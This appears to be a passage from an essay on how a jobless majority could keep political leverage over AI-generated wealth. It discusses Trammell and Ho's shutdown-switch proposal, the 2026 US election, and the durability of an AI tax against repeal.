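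All these claims depend on the government obeying its courts. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme alternative that would not rely on courts: each citizen would own some machinery and have a switch to shut it down or destroy it. People could turn off capital as workers now withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be immensely risky if done badly. But only this proposal would give people without jobs something close to the power to strike, though a government with automated police could try to confiscate the switches.

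### What voters could do in 2026

American voters still had considerable power in November 2026, when they gave Democrats both houses of Congress. The delay to Medicaid's work requirements soon afterwards may have been partly a response to that result.

The election is a poor test of what a jobless majority could achieve. Unemployment was about 4%, and as of July the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence of widespread disruption from AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that AI was not among Americans' 20 most important issues. It describes voters as anxious about AI but still far from demanding specific policies to punish the industry.

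*Position* urges governments to pass an AI tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. This is sensible if the state-dependence argument is right, but a later government without that incentive could repeal the tax or keep the proceeds. Acemoglu and Robinson's rulers have the same difficulty making a believable promise. A claim is safer if it is harder to repeal than to keep. The Senate's 60-vote rule and the presidential veto now make it harder to create a right to a share of AI profits, but they would help protect that right once it existed. They would not make it safe, because Congress cut benefits in 1996 and 2025 through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and both times the president signed the law.
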